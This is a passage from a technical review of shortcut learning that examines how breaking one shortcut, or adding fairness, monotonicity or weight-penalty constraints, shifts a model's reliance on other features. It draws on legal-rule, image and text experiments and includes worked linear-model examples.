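The networks trained on 50,000 type A claims show why it is risky to rely on SHAP alone. Patient type and distance had high SHAP scores, as they should in a network that has learned the rule, yet these networks scored only 64.44% on the patient-distance test. A network could get such a score by refusing in-patients' spouses only beyond 86 miles and out-patients' spouses only within 14. It would get every in-patient claim between 50 and 86 miles wrong, and every out-patient claim between 14 and 50. Its decisions would still depend on both columns, so the misplaced cut-offs might not lower the SHAP scores much.

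Bench-Capon had encountered the opposite problem with an older technique, training a network in reverse to produce typical input values from the decision. The technique ranked two noise columns above sex and failed to pick out distance or patient type. Valid claims can come from near or far and involve either kind of patient, so the average values of those two columns don't show that they matter.

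### The same failure in Dutch tort law

Under Dutch law, a person must repair damage only if several conditions hold. One is imputability, meaning the person was at fault or is answerable for the cause under the law or common opinion. Steging and colleagues reduced the law to ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases. Networks with three hidden layers trained on 500 cases scored 98.23% on a general test, but 91.45% on 128 cases that depended only on imputability.

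That sounds good until you notice that the answer was yes in 112 of the 128 cases, so always answering yes would score 87.5%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is harder to inflate in this way. With $TP$ and $TN$ for correct yes and no answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ for wrong ones, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Steging (2022) reports in *Responsible AI* that the networks' MCC was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0. Their average output was 0.875 on the 16 cases where it should have been 0. Steging and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks got 87.5% of those cases wrong, or 14 of 16, although an accuracy of 91.45% allows at most about 11 errors. On either count, the networks mostly ignored imputability.

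The cause is probably the same as with the pension benefit. Of the 912 possible cases in which the person owes nothing, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set with 250 cases in which the person owes nothing would include about four that fail this way. Steging and colleagues did not retrain the tort-law networks on data that isolated the condition, so this experiment shows the weakness but not the effect of correcting it.

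### Retraining on Article 6

The later study of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, tests every condition before and after retraining. It builds on a model of the article from *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, by Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon. Steging, Renooij and Verheij used a version of that model to generate artificial cases in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*. In their version, 32 yes-or-no facts determine five issues, and the court finds a violation only if all five are true.

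Their method starts with an ordinary accuracy test. They then build a dedicated test set for each issue, see which issues the network handles badly, and retrain it on data designed to correct the weakness. Here the new data had the same size and the same balance of verdicts as the old, but each case without a violation failed exactly one issue. Steging and colleagues trained 100 networks on each kind of data and multiplied the MCC by 100:

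| Test | Original data | Tailored data |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

Retraining improved scores on issues 3 and 5, the two most complex, and left scores on issues 1, 2 and 4 steady. Those three scores were already near the maximum and could have fallen a long way, so the fact that they didn't is good evidence that retraining did no harm there. Unlike the pension networks, these networks also improved slightly on ordinary cases.

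SHAP values for the facts behind issues 3 and 5 rose with the tailored data, while facts behind the simpler issues kept high values. The steady test scores don't prove that reliance on the simpler issues stayed the same. The data also had no noise columns, so the experiment can't show whether retraining would have changed a network's reliance on irrelevant facts.

### Small, noisy and incomplete data

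Steging and colleagues varied the amount of Article 6 data from 10 to 40,000 cases. The tailored data gave better results than the original data on both the regular and dedicated tests, and its advantage was largest when there were few cases. This is the reverse of the pension result, where tailored data hurt performance on ordinary claims more when the dataset was smaller. The pension task may need more examples because it has 52 irrelevant columns and two conditions in which a number's effect depends on another column, but neither study tested this explanation.

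One experiment imitated errors in legal records by flipping randomly chosen facts in the training cases while leaving the verdicts unchanged. Tailored data did better on the regular test when fewer than about 30% of the facts were wrong, and on the dedicated tests up to about 40%. Near 50%, performance collapsed with either kind of data. An error rate of 30% would mean about ten wrong facts per case, far more than in most real datasets.

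To simulate missing information, the researchers replaced facts with 0.5, halfway between no and yes. Networks trained on tailored data did better at every level of missing information tested, except when all the facts were missing and nothing could be learned. The researchers point out that real errors are likely to be less random. A court might decide a case wrongly, or several related facts might be wrong together, and the facts missing from a real case file are usually the irrelevant ones.

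### An experiment that teaches only one condition

Each of these experiments changes more than one thing about the training data. About 58% of refused claims fail the spouse condition in type A data, but only 17% do in type B data. The spouse column is therefore a much weaker predictor of refusal in type B data, and the same is true of savings, contributions and absence. If a network's reliance on savings changed after type B training, the cause could be what it learned about age, what it learned about savings, or the weaker link between savings and refusal. The tailored Article 6 data changes all five issues at once in the same way.

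A cleaner experiment would start from a network trained on type A claims and continue its training on the same data plus, say, 200 pairs of claims that teach only the age condition. Both claims in a pair meet the other five conditions and are identical except that one claimant is old enough and the other isn't, so within the pairs only age can predict the correct decision.

Even these pairs would slightly weaken the link between the other conditions and refusal, because they add refused claims that meet all of those conditions. One control group should therefore train on the same pairs, but with the refused claim in each pair chosen at random. Random decisions could also harm the networks, so a second control group should get 400 extra type A claims instead of the pairs.

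Researchers would then run all the networks on six tests, one for each condition, and compute SHAP values for all 64 columns on one fixed set of claims. If the networks that learned the age rule did worse on the savings test than both control groups, that would be a collateral shift that neither extra training nor the change in the columns could explain. A higher SHAP value for a noise column would be another such shift, if it remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of columns tested.

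Repeating the experiment for each condition would give a six-by-six table, with the condition taught in the rows and the condition tested in the columns. The diagonal would show how well the networks learned each condition they were taught, and the other 30 cells would show how that training affected the remaining conditions. The program that accompanies *Arguments, rules and cases in law* already generates both type A and type B claims, so the main work left would be to make the pairs and the four missing tests.

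## Why does breaking one shortcut change the influence of other features?

Many classifiers add up evidence from several features and base their answer on the total. If new training data breaks a shortcut, it no longer contributes to the total, and the remaining features decide cases that the shortcut used to influence. Right answers can then become wrong even when the classifier relies on every other feature exactly as much as before. Alavi works out when this happens in a simple linear model, which isolates the effect of breaking one feature. The pension experiments couldn't isolate it because their retraining data changed several columns at once.

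### One core feature and several shortcuts

The label in Alavi's model is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each feature points to one label or the other. In the training data, the core feature points to the correct label with probability $p$, and shortcut $j$ does so with probability $\rho_j$. Given the label, the features err independently of each other.

Alavi measures a feature's strength by its salience, the log-odds that it is right:

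$$s_c = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad s_j = \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}.$$

A feature that is right half the time has a salience of zero. Log-odds are the natural unit for salience because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds of a label, and so add to its log-odds. Logistic regression computes log-odds as a weighted sum of the features. With unlimited data it learns the saliences exactly, so each feature adds its salience to the score of the label it points to.

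Breaking a shortcut means replacing its value in the training data with a coin flip and keeping the label. The shortcut then predicts the label correctly only half the time, so its salience and weight fall to zero. The other features predict the label as often as before, so their weights stay the same.

Now take the test cases in which the core feature is right. Let $U$ be the set of unbroken shortcuts, and let $z_j$ be $+1$ if shortcut $j$ points to the right label and $-1$ if it points to the wrong one. The score in favour of the right answer, called the margin, is

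$$M = s_c + \sum_{j \in U} z_j s_j.$$

The classifier is right exactly when the margin $M$ is positive. Breaking a shortcut that points to the right label lowers $M$ by $s_j$, so a right answer becomes wrong if $0 < M \le s_j$.

The margin is lowest in the group where every unbroken shortcut points to the wrong label. It equals $s_c - \sum_{j\in U}s_j$ there, and breaking any shortcut raises it. Breaking a shortcut therefore never lowers the worst group's accuracy, even when other groups get worse. A developer doesn't need to break every shortcut, because the model classifies every group correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the unbroken shortcuts.

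### A worked example

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples, shortcut 1 in 95% and shortcut 2 in 80%. Their saliences are $\log 9 = 2.20$, $\log 19 = 2.94$ and $\log 4 = 1.39$. The table gives the margin in each group.

| Misleading shortcuts | Nothing broken | Shortcut 2 broken | Shortcut 1 broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
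| Shortcut 2 only | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Shortcut 1 only | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Both | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

In the group where only shortcut 1 misleads, the core feature and shortcut 2 together outweigh shortcut 1 at first, giving a margin of $2.20 + 1.39 - 2.94 = 0.64$. Breaking shortcut 2 removes its 1.39 and lowers the margin to −0.75, so the right answers in this group become wrong. The worst group's margin improves from −2.13 to −0.75, but its answers stay wrong. Breaking shortcut 1 instead makes every margin positive, so shortcut 2 doesn't need to be broken.

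The weight on shortcut 1 stays the same when the developer breaks shortcut 2. Shortcut 1's mean absolute Shapley value shows no collateral shift either, but its share of the total rises from 45% to 57% because the total falls.

A developer who compared the two edits by ordinary accuracy would choose the wrong one. On cases like the training data, the original classifier is right 96.7% of the time. Breaking shortcut 2 lowers this to 95% and leaves a classifier that follows shortcut 1 in every case. Breaking shortcut 1 lowers it to 90%, but the classifier then follows the core feature.

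The weights stay fixed only because the features' errors are independent. If two equally strong shortcuts tended to fail on the same images, their information would partly overlap, and logistic regression would give each less weight than its own log-odds. Breaking one would then raise the other's weight, so absolute reliance would change as well. Real networks may have further interactions. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, reports that models trained with more than one shortcut performed in between those trained with one each. It suggests that adding a weak shortcut made the models rely less on a strong one, but does not test this.

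### Whac-a-Mole in image classifiers

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) first documented that making a model rely less on one shortcut can make it rely more on another. The paper introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of images made by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding another object beside each car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. A matching object might be a fire hydrant for an urban car or a cow for a country car.

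An ordinary classifier scored 97.6% on images with the same mix as the training data. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points when only the object was, and 69.2 points when both were, which is far more than the sum of the first two drops. A classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature can produce this pattern, because the car and one helpful shortcut often outweigh one misleading shortcut, but the car alone rarely outweighs two.

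Li and colleagues then tested four correction methods that need labels for the shortcuts, giving each method the labels for only one shortcut at a time. In all eight combinations, the gap for the unlabelled shortcut grew to between 1.2 and 3.9 times its original size. The largest increase came from a method that resamples the training data, which widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points when given only the object labels. Alavi's rule predicts these wider gaps, and it also predicts that accuracy would improve on images where both shortcuts misled the model, as it did in all eight combinations, though only slightly in some.

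The figures also show that a classifier can have a small object gap and still rely on the object. If a classifier ignored the object, images with only a misleading background would be about as hard as images where both shortcuts mislead. This was true of the resampling method, which had gaps of 60.2 and 62.4 points. Group DRO, a method that gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss, cut the object gap to 0.5 points. But its gap was 31.4 points when only the background was misleading and 54.9 when both shortcuts were, so the object evidently still mattered when the background was misleading.

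Methods that infer shortcuts without labels train a model briefly and use its early predictions to identify them. After one pass through the data, the classifier's answers matched the background in 82.6% of images. It learned to use the object later. The length of this initial training determined which shortcut one such method, EIIL, broke. After one pass, EIIL left a background gap of 4.2 points and an object gap of 24.7 points. After two passes, the gaps were 21.5 and 6.8 points.

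Evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in the ImageNet image collection carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut one standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. It also raised accuracy on cartons, by 30 points in the baseline for their comparison of corrections. This gain rose to 36 points with training on images with altered textures, and also with training on images with altered backgrounds, which suggests that the networks relied more on the watermark. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a six-point difference is three pictures. The loss of accuracy across all classes barely changed, from 25.4 points in the baseline to 25.9 with altered textures and 25.0 with altered backgrounds.

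### Tests of the additive rule

Alavi first checked the rule on simulated data that met its assumptions. With 100,000 training examples, the rule mispredicted 0.39% of 7,680 group results, and all of the mispredicted results were near-ties. It predicted 813 cases in which breaking a shortcut would make a group worse, and 98.4% of these occurred. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples, 35% of the predicted cases occurred, because the model still gave some weight to the shortcuts that the edits were meant to break.

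Deep networks don't meet the rule's assumptions, but the rule still predicted most of what happened in them. One test used small pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each matched the correct label 95% of the time. A network trained on these pictures scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% in its worst group. Alavi then trained networks with every combination of broken shortcuts and tested them on every group. In groups where the newly broken shortcut had helped and an unbroken one still misled the network, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. With all four broken, worst-group accuracy reached 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% possible from the animals alone.

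Groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been broken lost 8.5 points when a further shortcut was broken, although the simple version of the rule predicts no change. That prediction depends on the core feature being right. In these pictures the animal was often hard to recognise, and the network had been relying on a helpful shortcut to classify those images correctly.

A second test used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with a watermark added to some. A pretrained network was then trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds.

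| Shortcuts broken | Accuracy where only the watermark misleads | Accuracy where only the background misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not applicable to this comparison | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not applicable to this comparison | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | not applicable to this comparison | not applicable to this comparison | 98.2% |

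The table leaves out groups whose misleading shortcut is already broken. Breaking the background shortcut lowered accuracy by 3.8 points in groups where only the watermark was misleading, and breaking the watermark shortcut lowered it by 5.7 points in groups where only the background was. Worst-group accuracy rose in both cases.

These tests compare accuracy, so they give stronger support to the additive rule than to the claim that the other weights stay fixed. Scores from different networks can be on different scales, and Alavi advises comparing only the order of the shortcuts' effects between runs.

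Breaking some shortcuts can make a network rely more on the ones that remain. Alavi broke four of eight shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures. Across the 15 groups where only the other four could mislead the network, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy got significantly worse in 11 of these groups and improved in none. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, raises the related concern that benchmarks mostly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, although removing those can push it towards unknown ones.

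The eight-shortcut experiment also shows that controlled edits can miss shortcuts. Randomising one shortcut rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still outweighed it. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, but measuring the change in the network's score revealed all eight in every run.

### Edits that change the core feature by mistake

An image generator that replaces the background of a landbird photograph might also turn the bird into a waterbird. If an automatic checker accepts the picture with its old label, the training data now contains an example whose core feature points to the wrong answer. Alavi calls this a false accept. When a fraction $\delta$ of the training examples are false accepts, the core feature's rate of agreement with the label falls from $p$ to

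$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta.$$

In the worked example this is $0.9 - 0.8\delta$. If only shortcut 1 is broken, the core feature stays stronger than shortcut 2, which is right 80% of the time, as long as fewer than 12.5% of the examples are false accepts. If both shortcuts are broken, this limit rises to 50% because the core feature has no other shortcut to compete with. A developer who breaks only some of the shortcuts therefore needs a more reliable checker than one who breaks them all.

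For the bird photographs, Alavi predicted a tolerance of 10% false accepts with only the background broken, but 5% cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The prediction assumed equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, but the smaller class made up only 21% of the data. Correcting for this lowers the predicted tolerance from 10% to 3% with only the background broken, and from 50% to 21% with both shortcuts broken. The corrected predictions fit the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. The cat and dog networks showed no sharp threshold. With all shortcuts broken, their worst-group accuracy fell gradually from 73.3% to 54.7% as false accepts rose to 30%.

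A single false accept can be enough to make a model rely on the unbroken shortcuts instead of the core feature, if both are otherwise always right in training. The false accept has the wrong core feature but the right unbroken shortcuts, so only those shortcuts fit every example. Gradient descent then moves towards the max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap and can ignore the core feature completely. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this.

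### Text edits that change the label

In edited text pairs, such as the two versions of the film review, a core feature and the label change together. This breaks shortcuts without anyone having to name them, but it can also break any core feature that the editor leaves unchanged, as happened with "gripping".

Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse the problem with a Gaussian model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the core features $x_r$ and shortcuts $x_s$ vary around averages that depend on it:

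$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2 I).$$

Training fits a linear function to the label by least squares. Core and shortcut features look alike in the original data, so the fitted model uses both. An ideal editor shifts every core feature by $-2y\mu_r$, which moves its average to that of the opposite class, and leaves the shortcuts unchanged. Across the original and edited examples, the shortcuts are then uncorrelated with the label, and their weights fall to zero.

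Suppose instead that the editor changes only some of the core features, $x_{r1}$, and leaves the others, $x_{r2}$, alone. The average of $x_{r2}$ is $y\mu_{r2}$ in both the original example and the edited copy, but the copy's label is $-y$. Their contributions to the correlation cancel, so $x_{r2}$ is uncorrelated with the label, as a shortcut is, and least squares gives it zero weight too.

Joshi and He compare this model with one trained on unedited data. Their measure of error is the average squared difference from the output of an ideal model, which uses all the core features and no shortcuts. In their test data, the shortcuts are noise. They also assume that every feature has unit variance around its class average and that $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ each have length 1. Under these assumptions, $m = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ is the share of the core signal that the editors change. Joshi and He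 conclude that incomplete edits are worse than none when

$$m < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767.$$

Their proof omits the covariance between the edited and unedited core features, which isn't zero in the test data because both vary with the label. Including it gives

$$\text{error}_{\text{unedited}} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error}_{\text{incomplete}} = \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)},$$

and the threshold becomes $m = 0.5$. Incomplete edits are still harmful in this model, but only if they miss more than half of the core signal. Neither number is an estimate for real text, where nobody knows how to measure $m$.

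### Training on one kind of edit

To see whether real edits have this effect, Joshi and He used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted human edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was the same number of unedited examples. They then tested each model on several types of edit:

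| Training data | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.16% | 74.94% | 76.77% | 74.36% | 69.25% | 65.76% |
| Word replacement | 79.70% | 68.61% | 71.46% | 69.90% | 66.00% | 61.76% |
| Insertion | 67.83% | 79.30% | 70.53% | 66.31% | 55.00% | 69.75% |
| Phrase replacement | 77.14% | 76.43% | 75.31% | 71.26% | 66.75% | 70.16% |

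Training on insertions lowered accuracy on word replacements, which Joshi and He call lexical edits, from 75.16% to 67.83%, and lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category that overlaps with several of the others, transferred better. It led to higher accuracy than training on unedited data for word replacements, insertions and deletions, but accuracy was about three points lower on quantifiers and, oddly, slightly lower on phrase replacements themselves.

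Some of these losses depend on which training examples were sampled. When Joshi and He drew new samples, training on insertions still lowered performance by 4 points on word replacements and 9 on negation. But training on word replacements, which had lowered performance on insertions by 6 points, now raised it by almost 3.

The amount of unedited data matters even more. In another experiment, edits made up only 10% of 7,000 training examples. Training with insertions then produced a score of 80.39% on word replacements, compared with 79.90% without edits. The many unedited examples still linked the other core features to the label, so using those features still helped the model predict it. Adding a small share of edited pairs to a large dataset should therefore do much less damage than the table suggests.

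Adding more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples also raised accuracy on a separate dataset of sentence pairs.

Human edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. In the original data, second sentences containing "no" or "not" tended to contradict the first. This tendency was stronger in the edited data, perhaps because adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. On sentence pairs that contained a negation word but weren't contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited examples and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

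### A small number of counterexamples

In Alavi's linear model, the core feature already has its full weight when the developer breaks a shortcut, but a neural network may not have learned it at all. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) studied this in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, using a small recurrent network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the number 2 appearing anywhere in the sequence. The core feature, which always determined the label, ranged from easy to hard. In the hardest version it was two identical numbers next to each other.

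The 200,000 original training sequences had either both features or neither. Jha and colleagues added sequences that had only the shortcut, labelled 0, and sequences that had only the core feature, labelled 1. Across all versions, adding more shortcut-only examples improved accuracy on test sequences with only the shortcut, but didn't significantly affect accuracy on those with only the core feature. In the hardest version, the networks could stop using the number 2 and still rely little on the repeated numbers.

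Adding up to about 2,000 core-only examples, or 1% of the original data, raised accuracy on sequences that had the core feature, but accuracy on the remaining sequences stayed flat or fell. The improvement was misleading because the networks were outputting 1 more often when there was no 2, whether or not the core feature was present. They had replaced one rule about the number 2 with another, and they began to use the core feature only after training with more core-only examples.

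Jha and colleagues also found that when core-only sequences made up about 1% of the training data, adding shortcut-only sequences could lower accuracy. They suggest that the networks had switched to a different weak feature, such as particular pairs of neighbouring numbers. Such pairs would help in training but not in the test, which used different numbers. This is plausible, but they didn't check which features the networks were using, so the evidence for it is indirect.

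In Alavi's image networks, the effect of retraining the last layer also depended on whether the network had already learned the core feature. Retraining only the last layer of the original cat and dog network on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The earlier layers had never learned to represent the animals. The bird network began with pretrained layers, and retraining its last layer was enough to reach 95.7%.

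### Newer language models

Modern language models also start from extensive pretraining, so they may already represent many of the core features that Jha and colleagues' networks had to learn from scratch. Joshi and He found some sign that pretraining changes how much edited pairs help. On a separate dataset, BERT scored 60.2% with the edited pairs, about the same as its 59.7% with unedited examples. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with the edited pairs and 73.8% without them.

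In text experiments, Alavi retested the broader idea of partial coverage on BERT and two newer models, DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A separate language model rewrote sentence pairs in twelve ways, such as making the second sentence wordier. The rewrites were meant to keep each pair's label. The main test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. In one experiment on BERT, an automated search began with the wordier sentences, and accuracy on HANS fell from 59.0% to 56.6%. Accuracy then rose to 62.3% as the search added other rewrites. Training on all twelve kinds from the start raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on BERT, 2 on DeBERTa-v3 and 1 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the gain was within the variation between runs.

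Alavi's rewrites keep the label, whereas Joshi and He's edits change it, and Alavi didn't vary the number of counterexamples as Jha and colleagues did. Because these experiments don't repeat the older ones, the 7-point loss from insertions is evidence only about RoBERTa, and the 1% figure only about a small recurrent network. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about half a billion weights, is tiny by current standards. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models that learn from examples in the prompt, lists how coexisting shortcuts influence each other as a topic for future research. Joshi and He's cross-tests would take little work or compute to repeat on a current open-weight model, since the edited pairs are public and each training set has only 1,400 examples.

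## Do fairness, monotonicity and other constraints shift the remaining columns of a table?

Adding a constraint to a model of tabular data can change how much the model relies on columns the constraint doesn't cover. Two fairness studies measured such shifts, but both imposed the constraint through the loss function. Direct evidence about training data that teaches a rule has to come from studies that put the constraint in the data, and those mostly measured accuracy and fairness instead of reliance.

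### Fairness

Adamczewski, Harder and Park (2020), in *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)*, trained classifiers on Adult, a dataset of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They removed race and sex, leaving 12 columns. They then used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict race from the classifier's output and the loss penalises the classifier when that network succeeds. They measured fairness by the percentage rule, which divides the less favoured group's rate of high-income predictions by the other group's.

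To measure importance, they froze each classifier $g$ and multiplied its inputs by non-negative numbers that add up to 1:

$$g(f_1x_1, \ldots, f_{12}x_{12}), \qquad \sum_j f_j = 1.$$

They then adjusted the distribution of these numbers to make the classifier's predictions as good as possible. A column that the classifier needs ends up with a large $f_j$.

Marital status was the most important column at first, followed by education and capital gain. As the fairness level rose from 44% to 96%, the importance of marital status barely changed, education and capital gain became less important, and age began to matter. The classifiers' AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random high earner above a random person who isn't one) also fell.

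These importances add up to 1, so they measure only relative reliance, but a simple linear model shows how a fairness constraint could also change absolute reliance. Let $b_j$ be column $j$'s weight before the constraint, and $d_j$ the difference between the two groups' averages in that column. Suppose the columns are uncorrelated and have unit variance. If the two groups must have the same average score, the least-squares weights become

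$$w_j = b_j - \frac{\sum_k b_kd_k}{\sum_k d_k^2}\,d_j.$$

With $b = (1, 1, 0.5)$ and $d = (0.4, 0, -0.2)$, the new weights are $(0.4, 1, 0.8)$. The first column loses weight because it favours the group with the higher average score. The second keeps its weight because it has no group difference. The third gains weight because it favours the other group. Education, marital status and age changed in the same three directions, but Adamczewski and colleagues didn't test whether group differences were the reason.

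Their privacy experiment on the same data suggests that age may have gained importance in the fairness experiment partly because training became harder. The privacy experiment added random noise to the training updates, which limits what the classifier can reveal about any one person. As the noise increased, the "relationship" column, with values such as husband and wife, became less important, while age and marital status became more important, even though the noise was not designed to make the classifier fairer. A control could apply the same adversarial penalty to a randomly assigned group label instead of race.

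Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances*, constrained a column's importance directly, again through the loss. They scaled importance so that the largest value in each case is 1, and penalised a column $s$ when its importance $I_s$ exceeded a limit $c$. The size of the violation is

$$\frac{\max(I_s - c,\, 0)}{1-c}.$$

They tried this on 1,000 German credit records with five columns: age, job, loan amount, loan duration and gender. Duration was the most important column in the original network, followed by amount and gender. When they set the limit on gender to zero, its importance fell to nothing and other columns, such as job, became more important. This is a collateral shift, although it is again relative because of the scaling. When they also penalised the other columns in proportion to their correlation with gender, age became less important, which was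 part of what they were enforcing.

On Adult, the penalty on race made predictions insensitive to changes in a person's recorded race, but gaps between the groups remained because other columns were correlated with race. Picchiotti and Gori then compared a version that also penalised the correlated columns with three standard methods. The fairness gap below is the difference between the two groups' rates of high-income predictions, averaged over people who do and don't earn that much, and zero is best.

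| Method | Where it acts | AUC | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | nowhere | 0.809 | −0.104 |
| Leaving out race | input columns | 0.781 | −0.080 |
| Undersampling | training data | 0.797 | −0.036 |
| Reweighing | training data | 0.792 | −0.062 |
| Importance penalty | loss | 0.810 | −0.063 |

Of these methods, undersampling and reweighing are the most similar to training data that teaches a rule. Undersampling drops some training records, and reweighing gives each record a weight so that race and income are unrelated in the weighted data. Picchiotti and Gori didn't report feature importance for either method, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the other columns shifted. Reweighing and the importance penalty reached almost the same fairness gap but different AUCs, so the two networks ranked people differently. This is possibly because they relied on different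 columns, although chance differences in training could also contribute.

### Monotonicity

A monotonicity constraint allows a model's output only to rise, or only to fall, as a feature increases. For example, a bank may require that a higher credit score never raises a customer's predicted risk of default. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) tested such constraints on five public credit datasets, using gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The software enforced the constraints by rejecting splits that would break the required direction, without any change to the training data.

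Koklev measured the cost as the percentage of AUC lost, and also trained models with every constraint deliberately reversed. These are the results for XGBoost, one of the three software libraries tested:

| Dataset | Constrained columns | AUC lost, correct direction | AUC lost, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Credit | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
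| German Credit | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Average | | 0.9% | 8.6% |

The average losses would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.793 with correct constraints and 0.731 with reversed ones. Koklev plotted how predictions changed with two of the constrained columns, repayment status and credit score, but reported no attributions for the unconstrained columns. The benchmark therefore measures how much the constraints reduced accuracy, but not whether they changed how much the model relied on the unconstrained columns.

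If risk falls as credit score rises, the best-fitting curve that can only go up is a flat line, so a reversed constraint nearly removes the column from the model. Predictions then depend more on the other columns, as they do in the additive model when a shortcut is broken. In the Polish data, reversing the constraints on 41 of 64 columns lowered AUC by only about 4%, which suggests that the other 23 columns held much of the predictive information. But the correct constraints had already hurt performance there, so some of them may not have matched the data, and reversing those would have done less harm. Comparing SHAP values for the 23 columns in the two models would show whether reliance on them rose.

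### Penalties on weights

Many developers add a penalty on large weights to the loss. An L1 penalty is based on the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to leave many weights at exactly zero. An L2 penalty is based on the sum of their squares. Neither penalty contains information about which columns are shortcuts.

Suppose $x_1$ is the intended feature, $x_2$ is a shortcut, and the correct output is $2x_1$. If the two columns are identical in training, any weights that add up to 2 give the same predictions:

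| Weight on intended feature | Weight on shortcut | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When the shortcut column is identical to another column, the L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split between them. The result then depends on details of the training procedure, and all the weight can end up on the shortcut. The L2 penalty is lowest when the columns share the weight equally. If the shortcut's values are twice as large, so that $x_2 = 2x_1$, a weight of 1 on the shortcut gives the same predictions as a weight of 2 on $x_1$. The L1 penalty is then 1 instead of 2, so L1 puts all the weight on the shortcut. Putting the columns on the same scale restores the tie.

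*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) uses perfect correlation to show that an L1 penalty can't guarantee less reliance on a shortcut. When the columns have equal scales, L1 can also put all the weight on a shortcut that combines several intended features. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, where the two features are independent with unit variance, and the shortcut is $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The L1 norm of the weights is 2 if the model uses the two features, but about 1.41 if it uses the shortcut. In a similar simulation by Hong and colleagues, L1 put all the weight on the shortcut, while L2 spread it across the columns.

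An L2 penalty can increase a shortcut's weight when columns are correlated, although Hong and colleagues also state that it always reduces the weight or leaves it the same. Suppose the output is exactly $x_1$, and a shortcut with the same variance has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Without a penalty, least squares gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 changes these to 0.725 and 0.225, so the model now relies on the shortcut. L2 also increased dependence on the shortcut in their own simulation.

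These penalties act through the loss, but they matter for rule-teaching data because a small set of hand-made examples can easily contain columns that always vary together. A developer who adds such examples should keep the penalty the same, so that only the data changes.

### Synthetic tables

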